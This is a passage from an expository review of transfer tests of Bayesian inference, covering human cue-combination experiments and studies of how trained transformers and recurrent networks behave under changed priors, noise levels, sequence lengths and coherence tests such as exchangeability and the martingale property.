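In one version of Lin and colleagues' game, the coins have a standard deviation of 8.5% of the screen's width, so the prior variance is 72.25. If the splashes have a standard deviation of 6%, the evidence variance is 36/5 = 7.2 and the weight is 72.25/79.45, or 0.91. When the splashes centre 10% of the screen's width to the right of the middle, the player should put the net 9.1% to the right. If the splashes' standard deviation then rises to 15%, the evidence variance becomes 45, the weight falls to 0.62, and the net should go 6.2% to the right.

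A Bayesian observer who knows the prior and can judge the new scatter can put the new value into the formula and change the guess on the first trial. An observer who relies on a lookup table learned from the tighter splashes has no entry for the wider ones. If this observer used the nearest entry, they would still put the net 9.1% to the right and would need feedback to move it to 6.2%. The experimenter therefore hides the coin's position after the change, or checks whether the response changes before feedback could have much effect.

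As in the bandit, scores would barely differ between a participant who switches to the optimal weight and one who keeps the old weight. With the wider splashes, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 5.3% of the screen's width at the optimal weight and 6.1% at the old one. Most experimenters therefore estimate the weight itself by plotting a participant's guesses against the centres of the splashes and measuring the slope.

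Maloney and Mamassian's transfer criteria extend this idea to other changes. *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action* (Maloney and Zhang, 2010) explains that the criteria test whether people can store and retrieve priors, likelihoods and payoffs independently of one another. (A likelihood describes how probable each observation is in each state of the world. Here, it describes how the splashes scatter around the coin.) People learn these components in some combinations and then face a combination that was not in the training.

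### New payoffs

The evidence for transfer is strongest when only the payoffs change. Maloney and Zhang review experiments by Trommershäuser and colleagues in which participants had 700 milliseconds to touch a green circle on a screen. Several hundred practice trials gave them a chance to learn how widely their touches scattered. Participants then lost points for touching a nearby red circle, so the best aim point moved away from it by an amount that depended on the penalty and on each participant's scatter. Participants aimed close to the best point in six arrangements, and their aim showed no trend over the first few trials.

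Hudson and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which participants earned points for reaches that arrived in one time window and lost points for those that arrived in another. They also simulated a learner that adjusted its timing after each penalty or miss. The learner's final average timing was close to the participants', but its successive reaches were correlated and their timing was usually more variable than during practice. People's reaches showed neither effect. In this case, gradual learning could be distinguished from transfer by the trial-by-trial record but not by average performance.

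People don't always succeed with new payoffs. When the screen had two penalty regions with different penalties, participants' aim points were consistently off in one direction. Wu and colleagues suggested that simpler layouts may have helped participants because the best aim point always lay on the line through the centres of the two circles. In another task, participants who had to divide a fixed time between two targets gave slightly more time to the first, even when the second was worth five times as much.

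### A familiar noise level with a different prior

Sato and Kording (2014), in *How much to trust the senses*, tested whether people could use a learned likelihood with a new prior. Kiryakova and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. For 400 trials with feedback, participants learned one prior, either narrow or wide, with both low-noise and high-noise evidence.
2. For 200 more trials with feedback, they learned the other prior with only one of the noise levels.
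3. They then faced the second prior with the other noise level, without feedback.

In the last stage, participants immediately gave this evidence a different weight than they had under the first prior. They had never received feedback on this pairing of prior and evidence, so they couldn't have learned a lookup-table entry for it. Sato and Kording concluded that people learn about the likelihood itself.

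Participants might also produce much the same change with a shortcut. In the second stage, they learned how the new prior affected the weight for one noise level, and they could have applied the same shift to the other. In the pond game, replacing the inaccurate thrower with an accurate one, whose coins have a standard deviation of 2.5%, lowers the optimal weight from 0.91 to 0.46 for the 6% splashes and from 0.62 to 0.12 for the 15% splashes. Subtracting the first shift, 0.45, from 0.62 would give 0.17, which is hard to distinguish from 0.12 in human data.

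Lin and colleagues' first experiment ruled out this shortcut. For 200 trials, each participant learned about two throwers, each paired with a different level of scatter. One thrower then appeared with both levels for 180 trials, during which participants saw scores but not the coin's position. For example, a participant might first learn the accurate thrower with tight splashes (optimal weight 0.46) and the inaccurate thrower with wide ones (0.62). The optimal weight for the inaccurate thrower with tight splashes is 0.91, which no average of the two learned weights can reach.

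During training, participants had already given the splashes too much weight in most conditions. In the new pairings, their weights depended on the thrower but not detectably on the scatter, an apparent failure of transfer. Lin and colleagues argue that the raw weights are affected both by mistaken estimates of the variances and by any failure to combine those estimates in the new condition. They therefore compare each participant with a Bayesian observer who has that participant's own estimates.

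To do this, they first measure how accurately the participant can find the centre of the splashes when there is no coin to catch, and use the variance of these errors as the evidence variance. The weight w that the participant learned in the coin game then gives an implied prior variance:

prior variance = evidence variance × w / (1 − w).

A participant who gives a weight of 0.8 to evidence with a variance of 10 behaves as if the prior variance were 40. If the new evidence has a variance of 40, the predicted weight is 0.5. The transfer score is the actual change in weight divided by the predicted change, so a participant whose weight falls only to 0.65 scores 0.5. A score of 1 means full Bayesian transfer, and 0 means none.

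Lin and colleagues ran the experiment with 96 participants and repeated it with 159. In the first run, the average score was 0.59 for participants who learned the throwers one after the other and 0.46 for those who learned them together. The medians in the second run were 0.52 and 0.50. Scores were reliably above 0 and below 1 in both runs. Lin and colleagues had expected that learning two priors at once would make transfer worse, but they found no reliable difference between the groups in either run.

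### New levels of noise

Kiryakova and colleagues tested people on a new noise level. Participants guessed the position of a hidden octopus from eight dots scattered around it. A white octopus and a black one each had their own part of the screen, and one strayed further from its usual place than the other. The first three blocks of 300 trials used dots with low or medium scatter, and dots with high scatter appeared only in the last two blocks. For the octopus that strayed further, the optimal weight on the dots was about 0.85 at medium scatter and 0.58 at high scatter.

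The 26 participants in the first experiment gave the new dots slightly less weight than the medium ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.10). Participants continued to see the true position after each guess, so a rote learner should have improved over the last two blocks, but the participants' weights did not change reliably. The results therefore fit neither a Bayesian observer nor a quick rote learner.

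Kiryakova and colleagues told another 12 participants that one octopus tended to stay in a particular area while the other moved around quite a bit. These participants gave the new dots significantly less weight than the medium ones (p = 0.03), but still far more than was optimal. A third group of 12 saw all three levels of scatter from the start, without the extra instruction, and also relied too much on the dots, so much of the error in the first two experiments may have had nothing to do with transfer.

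Participants in the first experiment knew something about the priors. On trials without dots, the standard deviation of their guesses was typically 1.4% of the screen's width for one octopus and 2.5% for the other, almost the same as the octopuses' own 1.3% and 2.5%. But they used this knowledge too little when dots were visible. Kiryakova and colleagues found that a model that weights the dots only by people's internal noise in using them accounts for much of the error. That model leaves out the further uncertainty about how far the dots' centre lies from the octopus.

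Lin and colleagues' second experiment tested one group on a new noise level inside the trained range and another on one outside it. Everyone learned to catch coins from the inaccurate thrower. One group trained with splashes whose standard deviations were 2.4% and 15% of the screen's width, then also saw splashes at 6%. The other group trained with 2.4% and 6% and was tested on 15%. (The article gives the smallest value as both 2.4% and 0.24%.) The first run had 75 participants and the second had 164.

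| New noise level | Median transfer score, first run | Median transfer score, second run |
|---|---|---|
| Between the trained levels | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Beyond the trained levels | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The difference between the groups was significant only in the second, larger run (p = 0.02, compared with 0.08 in the first). Lin and colleagues' abstract describes both groups as suboptimal, but neither run showed a significant difference from the Bayesian prediction for the group tested between the trained levels. The lack of a significant difference is not strong evidence of full transfer, because individual scores varied widely. The middle half of that group's scores spanned 1.04 in the first run and 1.39 in the second.

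The scores are also sensitive to small errors in the weights, because most participants placed nearly all their weight on the splashes. A participant with a weight of 0.98 on the 6% splashes behaves as if the prior variance were 49 times the evidence variance. With a weight of 0.99, the ratio is 99. If the evidence variance rises in proportion to the variance of the splashes, the predicted weight on the 15% splashes is 0.89 in the first case and 0.94 in the second. An actual weight of 0.93, the median in the larger run, would score 0.54 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that weights close to 1 can produce unrealistic scores, and they excluded outliers to limit the problem, which reduced the number of participants.

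### Changing the form of the response

Maloney and Zhang also describe a comparison test, which estimates a person's prior from two different experiments. If the person seems to have different priors for the same quantity in the two tasks, they see "serious grounds to question the entire Bayesian enterprise." They would not count a wrong prior alone against the Bayesian account, since people may have learned the environment imperfectly.

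In *Policies or Knowledge*, Chambers, Fernandes and Kording tested whether people can use a learned prior in a new kind of decision. If people store a distribution of positions as knowledge, they should be able to use it for any decision about those positions. If they have instead learned a policy, which links what they see to a particular action, much of what they learned may not carry over to a new kind of decision. Participants learned a spatial prior in a task where they moved to an estimated position, then made perceptual judgements by choosing between two alternatives. The published version reports that the priors implied by these choices were consistently broader than those implied by the movements, and concludes that what people learn in such tasks is more like a policy than knowledge.

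A broader prior has less influence on the answer. In the pond game with 15% splashes, doubling the prior's standard deviation from 8.5% to 17% would raise the optimal weight on the splashes from 0.62 to 0.87. If participants had learned only where to move for each stimulus, one would expect the prior to disappear, but it did not. The comparison depends on a model of how people make each kind of choice. If the model for the two-choice task left out some source of error, the estimated width of the prior could be wrong.

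Other experiments found that priors are tied to movements even when the question stays the same. In *Previous Motor Actions Outweigh Sensory Information in Sensorimotor Statistical Learning*, participants learned where a hidden target tended to be and answered with eye movements, either towards the chosen location or in the opposite direction. When they had to switch to the other response, their performance fell almost to the level of beginners, although they knew the target's location followed the same pattern. They also seemed to learn more from their own earlier guesses than from the visual hints.

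The form of the response can affect how quickly people learn separate priors. *Concomitant motor responses facilitate the acquisition of multiple prior distributions* (2025) describes a timing experiment by Roach and colleagues with one set of short durations and one set of long ones. Participants who pressed a key for both sets initially treated them as one distribution and took about a thousand trials to separate them. Those who pressed a key for one set and spoke for the other learned two priors quickly. This could mean that people store a policy for each movement, or that they are Bayesian learners who use the movement as a clue to which prior applies.

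### Explanations of partial transfer

Slow learning of the new condition would explain why people shift in the right direction but not far enough. Lin and colleagues tested this by comparing the first and last ten trials with each new combination, and found no reliable improvement. But their participants saw only scores at this stage, so even a learner that depended on feedback would have had little information to learn from. Kiryakova and colleagues' participants had full feedback and didn't improve either, but they had only 100 trials with each new pairing. That may have been too few if separating two priors can take a thousand.

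Alternatively, people may learn a weight for each trained noise level and interpolate the rest. Lin and colleagues tested a version of this idea in which the weight is a linear function of reliability, the inverse of the variance. A standard statistical comparison favoured the Bayesian model, and the linear model predicted no transfer beyond the trained range. But the result depends on the choice of scale. The table shows the predictions of two straight-line rules for the second experiment, assuming participants had learned both training weights perfectly.

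| Standard deviation of new splashes | Optimal weight | Line through standard deviation | Line through reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6%, between the trained levels | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 15%, beyond the trained levels | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

A rule that interpolates linearly in the standard deviation comes close to the optimum between the trained levels and falls short of it beyond them. Its transfer scores would be about 1.15 and 0.68, a pattern similar to the one Lin and colleagues found. Using 0.24% for the tightest splashes gives the same pattern. This rule never combines a prior with a likelihood, so rejecting one linear rule doesn't rule out interpolation in general.

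This explanation works less well for the first experiment, in which the right weight could lie outside the range of the two learned weights. Participants still moved about half the predicted distance, and in the larger run the scores did not differ reliably between pairings. However, a person might know from everyday life that widely scattered clues deserve less trust, and adjust the weight without calculating how much less.

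Lin and colleagues favour approximate inference. They suggest that people may learn to map what they see directly to an approximate posterior, which is accurate in conditions like those in training and less accurate elsewhere. By contrast, an observer who has learned the task's true structure should, in their view, transfer equally well to noise levels between and beyond the trained ones. This comparison depends on people being able to judge a new level of scatter equally well whether it lies between or beyond the trained levels.

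In a game where people only place a net to catch a coin, an approximate posterior and an interpolated table of net positions can produce the same guesses. Changing the payoff could help distinguish them. If missing the coin on the left were penalised more heavily than missing it on the right, someone with even a rough posterior could work out how far to move the net, but a stored net position contains no information about the uncertainty around it.

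Lin and colleagues also point to a complementary test, in which the experimenter changes the components without changing the optimal policy. In the pond game, doubling the standard deviations of both the coins and the splashes leaves the optimal weight unchanged. Someone who had learned only the weight could carry on as before, but someone who computed it from separate estimates would do worse for a while if one estimate adjusted to the change before the other. A temporary drop in performance would therefore be evidence for Bayesian computation.

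## What trained networks predict when the tasks change

Machine learning researchers can run transfer tests on a network by freezing its weights and changing the task. Whether the network then agrees with a Bayes-optimal agent depends on which agent it is compared with. After 101 heads and 99 tails from a fair coin, the Bayes-optimal agent for training coins with heads probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 predicts heads with probability 0.70. A Bayes-optimal agent with a wider prior, uniform over all biases, predicts 0.505, and an agent that knows the true coin predicts 0.50.

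### Coins that change without warning

In 2023, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 coin flips in which a new coin replaces the old one at hidden times. Each coin's bias comes from the Beta(½, ½) prior. The network's input is only heads and tails, so an optimal predictor must allow for the chance that the latest flips come from a new coin.

Suppose five heads follow 20 tails. An agent that assumes a single coin predicts heads with probability 5.5/26, or 0.21. If the coin changed just before the first head, only the five heads are relevant, and the agent should predict heads with probability 5.5/6, or 0.92. Under this prior, the 25 flips are 53,130 times as likely with the change as without it (25!/(20! × 5!)). Even if a change at that point had a prior probability of only 1/256, and no other change was possible, the agent should be almost sure that it happened and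 predict heads with probability about 0.91.

A sequence of 256 flips has 255 places where the coin could change, and therefore 2^255 combinations of changes to consider. Genewein and colleagues used two exact Bayesian algorithms that avoid listing them all:

- PTW (partition tree weighting) assumes that changes come from repeated halving. With probability 1/2 the sequence splits in the middle, each half then splits with probability 1/2, and so on. A change after flip 128 has probability 1/2, a change after flip 64 or 192 has probability 1/4, and a change after any odd-numbered flip has probability 1/256.
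- LIN allows every combination of changes, but makes a change less likely the longer a coin has been in use. The probability is 1/2 after a coin's first flip, 1/4 after its second and 1/6 after its third.

Each algorithm is Bayes-optimal for its own prior, so it can serve as the reference agent for networks trained on that prior. Genewein and colleagues trained five kinds of network, including LSTMs and transformers, from ten random starting points each, and compared average losses on 10,000 new sequences. After training on LIN's prior, every network in every run matched LIN almost exactly. On PTW's prior, the best run of each kind was close to optimal, though the simplest recurrent network did slightly worse. When the coin changed at fixed intervals, the networks learned the schedule and performed as well as a predictor that knows when each change occurs.

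For the transfer test, the researchers drew the number of flips per coin uniformly from 1 to 256. They still compared the networks with exact LIN and exact PTW, each with its original prior. The LIN-trained networks had losses very close to exact LIN's. The PTW-trained networks did slightly better than exact PTW, though this advantage tended to be smaller for the kinds of network that had matched PTW more closely in training.

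The new sequences suited PTW less well than LIN. LIN gives positive probability to a sequence whose only change comes after flip 100. PTW can put a change there only by dividing the sequence into seven segments, and it has to learn a new coin in each. Small departures from PTW might therefore have lowered the networks' loss on such sequences, even though they count as failures when the networks are judged by their agreement with PTW.

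Neither algorithm is optimal for uniformly drawn lengths. Networks trained directly on those lengths did better than exact LIN, and Genewein and colleagues know of no exact Bayesian algorithm for that prior. The LIN result is good evidence that the networks had kept their training prior, but it concerns average losses rather than individual predictions.

### Sequences longer than those in training

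Genewein and colleagues also tested the PTW-trained networks on sequences of up to 4,096 flips. The networks' losses rose further above PTW's as the sequences grew, but they still performed reasonably well. The LSTM and an LSTM with a stack memory did best.

A prior over 256-flip sequences doesn't determine what happens at flip 257, so the reference agent for longer sequences must be chosen with care. With a single unchanging coin, one can simply keep flipping it. With PTW, one could start a second 256-flip sequence or build a new prior for the whole length. Genewein and colleagues built a new prior. For 512 flips, it gives a change after flip 256 a probability of 1/2 and a change after flip 128 a probability of 1/4, down from 1/2 in the training prior. A network that kept its training prior perfectly would therefore do worse than this reference agent.

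The errors partly fit that explanation. In 500 sequences of 512 flips, the networks generally assigned a lower probability to a change after flip 256 than the new PTW prior did. At that point, all of them except the transformer predicted better than PTW when no change occurred and worse when one did. Networks trained on 32 flips also did worse on shorter and longer sequences than networks trained on those lengths. A prior for the wrong length could explain both results, whereas memory that breaks down over time could explain only the worse predictions on longer sequences.

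Some networks cannot detect how long a sequence is. Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Universal priors*, analyse transformers that receive all their observations at once, without positional information. For each observation, such a network's output depends only on that observation and on the proportions of the different values in the whole input. Repeating the whole input four times therefore doesn't change the outputs.

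In the coin game, a network could be trained to predict always after exactly 20 flips, given only the fraction of heads, f. With a uniform prior, its optimal prediction in training is (20f + 1)/22. After 80 heads in 80 flips, it would still predict 21/22, or 0.955, just as it would after 20 heads in 20 flips. The rule of succession gives 81/82, or 0.988, for 80 flips.

Cannella and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let n be the number of observations in training and N the larger number in the test. The ideal network then acts on a fractional posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power below one:

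fractional posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^α, with α = n/N.

Bayes' rule has α = 1. The reference agent that describes the network therefore has the training prior but discounts the evidence.

Cannella and colleagues study a problem like that of an insurer who knows how many accidents each driver has had and wants to estimate each driver's underlying accident rate, without knowing how rates vary in the population. Each training batch of drivers comes from a new population. They measure how much the network's error exceeds that of an agent that knows the true population. For inputs of length N, longer than the training length n, they bound this excess at roughly 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas a full Bayesian update would lower the bound to roughly 1/N. In their experiments, transformers trained on 512 observations kept improving on longer inputs, but the improvement tended to level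 off.

To check the mechanism, they trained transformers on two, five or ten possible populations, for which they could compute the Bayesian estimates directly. They varied α and found that the transformers' outputs were closest to the fractional posterior when α was about n/N. This is stronger evidence than the levelling off of the error, which many kinds of failure could cause, because few of them would also match the predicted α at several combinations of lengths. The theory requires a network without position information or causal masking (which limits each position to earlier inputs), so it doesn't apply directly to the transformers that Genewein and colleagues trained, or to ordinary language models.

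### New tasks from the training distribution

Another kind of test keeps the task distribution but uses only new tasks. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) designed "Bayesian wind tunnels", tasks for which the exact posterior is known and memorization is infeasible.

In one of these tasks, each sequence has its own secret code, which pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output. The network sees the pairs one at a time and predicts the output for each new input. There are 20! (about 2.4 × 10^18) possible codes, and training used only 100,000 sequences, so a table of the codes seen in training would almost never include the code for a new sequence. A table of the histories seen in training would fail almost as badly, because the first five outputs could occur in 1.86 million ways even if the inputs always came in the same order.

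The reference agent is Bayes-optimal for the training prior, under which all codes are equally likely. It gives equal probability to every output that hasn't yet appeared, so after 15 pairs each of the five remaining outputs has probability 1/5. Over 2,000 new sequences, the average KL divergence between this agent's predictions and the transformer's was 0.00082 nats for inputs that had not appeared before.

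In another task, each sequence comes from a system that moves between five hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The sequence opens with the probabilities that govern the system, which differ between sequences. The reference agent updates its probability for each hidden state after every symbol. Here the average divergence was 0.00011 nats. Agarwal and colleagues report that networks of similar capacity without attention or recurrent memory had errors orders of magnitude larger.

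These results rule out the possibility that the network looks up its predictions in a table of tasks or histories much more convincingly than an ordinary held-out test in a short coin game. They don't show what the network would do under a different prior, because the test codes and systems come from the training distribution. A network can also solve the code task with a very simple rule, since spreading its probability evenly over unused outputs gives the Bayesian prediction after every history without representing the remaining codes. The hidden-state task is harder to solve with such a shortcut, because the correct prediction depends on probabilities that change from one sequence to the next.

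### Few training tasks or many

Training on a finite list of tasks gives two natural reference agents. One is Bayes-optimal for the tasks on the list, and the other for the wider distribution from which the researchers drew the list. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) compared trained transformers with both in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*.

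Each task was a set of weights. The network saw example inputs and outputs, where each output was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and had to predict the next output. The agent for the list of training tasks considers only the weights on that list and averages over them according to how well they fit the examples. The agent for the wider prior uses ridge regression, which fits new weights to the examples while pulling them towards zero. The transformers followed the agent for the list when trained on few tasks, but when trained on many they followed ridge regression and could handle weights that were not on the list.

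This was surprising because only the agent for the list minimises the expected training loss, however long the list is. A network that follows the wider prior is therefore not fully optimal on its training tasks.

The disadvantage of following the wider prior shrinks as the list grows, though. For example, a network might predict rolls of loaded six-sided dice. Genewein and colleagues restate a general bound which implies that an agent that knows the die is one of eight equally likely dice loses at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits more than an agent that knows which die it is, however many rolls it predicts. An agent with a uniform prior over all loaded dice predicts each face with probability (times rolled + 1)/(rolls + 6), and over 100 rolls it loses an average of about 9.7 bits more than the agent that knows the die. Knowing the list of eight therefore reduces the loss by at least 6.7 bits on average.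 With 1,024 dice on the list, the limit is 10 bits, so the bound no longer guarantees that knowing the list helps over 100 rolls.

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) studied when the switch occurs and what causes it. They trained small transformers on dice, linear regression and Markov chains (sequences in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend on the current one). Three major tasks made up 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of minor tasks shared the other 10%. They then measured whether each network's predictions were closer to the agent for the training prior or to the agent for the wider prior.

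The training prior described the networks' predictions better with few minor tasks and early in training, while the wider prior did with many minor tasks and later in training. The switch came earlier when there were more minor tasks.

Adding minor tasks also left fewer sequences for each one. With 1,024 minor dice, each appears in only one sequence out of 10,240, so a network has little chance to learn it. When Yan and colleagues kept the number of sequences per minor task constant, the switch disappeared over the range they could test. Making the network 16 times as wide, or training it for longer, only delayed the switch. They conclude that the switch depends on the amount of data per task and not on the network's capacity. They link this to work by Carroll and colleagues, who found solutions that generalize to new tasks at one stage of training and fade later.

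A network that follows the wider prior may thus do so because it hasn't seen enough of each training task to learn the narrower one. More data on the same tasks could make it a better Bayesian agent for its training prior and a worse predictor on new tasks. (The measure that Yan and colleagues use to map the switch shows only which agent is closer, so a network could favour one of them on this measure and still be some way from both.)

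One network can also contain both kinds of behaviour. Yan and colleagues found directions in the networks' internal activity that distinguish the major tasks, and removed those directions. They then did the same with a separate set, chosen for their effect on held-out data from the minor tasks. The table shows how much each removal raised the loss, as a percentage of the reduction the network had gained from using the earlier part of the sequence.

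| Tasks | Major-task directions removed: loss on major tasks | Major-task directions removed: loss on new tasks | Separate directions removed: loss on major tasks | Separate directions removed: loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |

Removing the same number of random directions raised the loss by only 2% to 3%. A network can therefore rely on largely different parts of its internal activity to make predictions on its main training tasks and on new tasks. Even if such a network matches Bayes-optimal predictions very closely on its main training tasks, that is little evidence of how it would respond to a new one.

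A network that matches the reference agent can also predict well on new tasks if the training prior is wide enough. In the accident-rate problem, Cannella and colleagues construct a simple training distribution for which the Bayes-optimal agent has a small error on every population whose rates stay below a fixed maximum. Its worst-case error is at most of order (log n)³ / (n (log log n)²), within a factor of log n of the best any method can achieve. This works because the prior puts enough probability near every possible population for the posterior to concentrate around the true one. A network close to this agent would predict well on new populations, but the proof assumes this closeness and doesn't show that training produces it.

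### Sources that break the structure of training

Feder and Urbanke used the Bayes-optimal agent for the training prior to predict how badly a transformer would do on sources that this prior excludes. In training, each of 64 tokens stood for a pair of numbers from 1 to 8, and this code was the same in every sequence. The two numbers followed separate Markov chains with new transition probabilities in every sequence, so there was no finite list of tasks to learn.

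In one test, the 64 labels were shuffled once and kept that way for the whole sequence. The reference agent still decodes each token as the pair it stood for in training and still treats the two numbers as independent, which increases its loss. For example, suppose the first number in a pair is 0 or 1 with equal probability at every step, and the second is always 0. If the shuffle swaps (1, 0) with (1, 1), the agent decodes every token as (0, 0) or (1, 1). Predicting the numbers separately gives a loss of one bit for each, or two bits per token, although the loss would be only one bit per token if the agent used the fact that the numbers always match.

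In general, the agent's loss above that of an agent that knows the source approaches

H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V).

Here U and V are the two numbers as the training code reads them, U′ and V′ are the next two, and H is entropy, the average loss of the best possible prediction. This excess remains however long the sequence is, just as the agent for two biased coins never learns that a coin is fair.

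After 1,024 tokens, the reference agent's excess loss was 1.039 bits per token and the transformer's was 1.040. For sources with more predictable transitions, the figures were 2.299 and 2.309. They agreed less closely early in a sequence. After 32 tokens from the more predictable sources, a two-layer transformer differed from the reference agent by 0.209 bits, and four-layer transformers differed by 0.062.

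This is a demanding test of whether the training prior persists, since the network has to reproduce large errors and not just predict well. However, loss alone, at a single length, might not distinguish the reference agent from a predictor that made no assumption about pairs. Such a predictor would eventually learn the shuffled source, but 1,024 tokens provide only about 16 observations of what follows each token, so its loss would still be substantial. Still, a coincidental match to within 0.01 bits on both kinds of source would be surprising.

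In another test, one or both chains received new transition probabilities after 256 tokens. The reference agent doesn't allow for a change, so it keeps counting the old evidence. A coin predictor that follows the rule of succession has the same problem. After about 256 flips of a 0.2 coin followed by 256 flips of a 0.8 coin, it predicts about 0.5. Networks trained on changing coins should respond in the opposite way because of their different training prior.

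The two chains are independent, so the reference agent's extra loss should be exactly twice as large when both change as when only one does. After 1,024 tokens, Feder and Urbanke predicted an extra loss of 0.345 bits per token for a change in both chains and measured 0.350. As they note, any predictor that treats the two numbers separately and in the same way would show this doubling. The transformer's loss also tracked the reference agent's before the change, through the jump and during the later decline, which is better evidence for Bayesian prediction.

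Another test examined the first appearance of a token, when the sequence contains no direct evidence about what follows it. In one family of sources, the same tokens tend to be common after every token, so the reference agent can use what followed other tokens. The eight-layer transformers came within 0.015 bits of its loss. In the most concentrated sources, after 64 tokens, a simpler predictor based on overall token frequencies did 0.211 bits worse than the reference agent, while the transformer did 0.012 bits worse. In a control family, where what followed other tokens is uninformative, the transformer gave all 64 tokens almost equal probabilities, as the reference agent does. These histories belong to the training distribution, but the results show that the transformer uses indirect evidence only when its training prior makes that evidence relevant.

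### Changes in the inputs

In regression, the inputs can also shift to a different range while the task distribution stays the same. Under Wakayama and Suzuki's bound, the Bayes gap between a network and its reference agent grows at most in proportion to the size of this shift. The reference agent is again Bayes-optimal for the training prior. It remains optimal after the shift because its posterior over functions depends on the observed inputs and outputs, but not on how likely those inputs were. Matching the reference agent therefore doesn't conflict with predicting well here, whereas it does for a fair coin.

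The analysis concerns their simplified transformer and squared error. It assumes bounded inputs, bounded outputs for every possible task function, and examples that are independent of one another once the task is fixed.

The theorem doesn't cover new task distributions, different noise levels, sequences longer than the training maximum, or examples that depend on earlier ones, as in a Markov chain. A coin game has no inputs apart from the flips, so the theorem doesn't help with a network that is given a new coin.

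A small Bayes gap also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions on the new inputs. Suppose every task multiplies the input by some number, and the posterior for that number has a standard deviation of 0.1. The prediction for an input of 1 then has a standard deviation of 0.1. For an input of 10, the standard deviation is 1, so the posterior variance is 100 times as large, even for the reference agent. Wakayama and Suzuki therefore treat this variance as a property of the new inputs.

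### Training for unfamiliar tasks

In all these experiments, the response to an unfamiliar task is a by-product of training on familiar ones. In *Beyond Bayes-Optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) made that response an explicit target. They point out that a Bayes-optimal agent is neutral towards ambiguity, meaning that it acts in a new situation as if it knew the relevant probabilities. Many people would rather bet on a coin they know to be fair than on one whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, but a Bayes-optimal agent would be indifferent, because each coin lands heads with probability 1/2 on the next flip.

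Grau-Moya and colleagues changed how meta-training generates the agent's experience, and produced agents that respond differently when they lack knowledge of a situation. These agents are designed to depart from the Bayes-optimal agent for the training prior, so a test of agreement with that agent would count the intended behaviour as an error. A fair test would compare them with a reference agent whose prior and attitude to ambiguity are both stated.

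## Coherence tests and evidence from inside the network

Comparing a system with a reference agent requires a stated prior, and nobody has written one down for a language model trained on internet text. Researchers can instead test whether the system's predictions after different histories could all come from some single prior. They can also look inside the network for something that works like a posterior. The results of both methods still depend on which histories the experimenter samples.

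### Exchangeability and the martingale property

A predictor is exchangeable if reordering a sequence never changes the probability it gives to that sequence. For example, the rule of succession gives heads-heads-tails probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 and tails-heads-heads probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, both of which equal 1/12. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) explains a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, which implies that a predictor is exchangeable exactly when it predicts like a Bayesian agent with some prior over the coin's bias.

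Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) point out in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that the theorem requires exchangeability at every length. Suppose someone shuffles two cards, one marked heads and the other tails, and turns them over. Heads-tails and tails-heads each have probability 1/2, so order makes no difference, but no prior over coins fits these probabilities, because any coin would sometimes give the same side twice.

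The martingale property is a weaker requirement. Given the flips so far, the predictor must give heads the same probability on the next flip as on any later one. After heads, tails, heads, the rule of succession gives heads a probability of 3/5. Another head would raise the prediction to 2/3, and a tail would lower it to 1/2. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 3/5 × 2/3 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 3/5, so the expected value of the next prediction equals the current one.

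Falck and colleagues illustrate the property with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company asks a language model to invent the other 50 results, one after another, and repeats this many times. The invented results add no new evidence, so on average they shouldn't change the model's prediction for the next real patient. If the average prediction does change, the model is in effect treating its own guesses as evidence.

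The table compares four coin predictors, all of which start at 1/2:

- The first follows the rule of succession.
- The smoothing predictor moves a tenth of the way towards each result, so it reaches 0.55 after one head.
- The streak predictor gives heads 2/3 after one head, 0.9 after two heads and 1/2 after one head and one tail, with the mirror image for tails.
- The last is Bayes-optimal for a game in which a new coin, with a uniformly distributed bias, replaces the old one after every two flips.

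| Predictor | Heads on flip 2, after one head | Heads on flip 3, after one head | Heads-heads-tails | Tails-heads-heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of succession | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Smoothing | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.111 | 0.114 |
| Streak | 0.667 | 0.767 | 0.033 | 0.083 |
| New coin every two flips | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.083 |

The smoothing predictor has the martingale property but isn't exchangeable, because it gives recent flips more weight. The streak predictor gives the same prediction after any two histories with the same counts, yet it isn't exchangeable either. Its predictions shift too much after runs, so under its own probabilities its confidence grows on average. The last predictor fails both tests although it follows Bayes' rule exactly, because its prior doesn't assume a single coin. Failing these tests is therefore evidence against Bayesian inference about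 one fixed coin, but not against Bayesian inference in general.

Passing coherence tests doesn't show that a system learns or computes anything. A system that always answers 1/2 is exchangeable, with a prior that contains only fair coins. A complete lookup table filled in with the rule of succession is also exchangeable.

### Language models and coin flips

Falck and colleagues tested models current in 2023 and 2024: Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In the main coin experiment, each model received 50 flips of a coin with a heads probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, then generated either 25 or 100 more. The researchers checked whether the average result stayed the same along the generated sequence, and whether one generated flip predicted the next flip any better than it predicted later ones.

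No finite sample passes such checks exactly, so they ran the same procedure on a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior and used its results to set 95% intervals. They note that a prior strongly favouring one side would have changed the intervals by only about 0.0001. The test therefore didn't depend much on guessing the model's prior correctly, provided the prior was over coins with a fixed bias.

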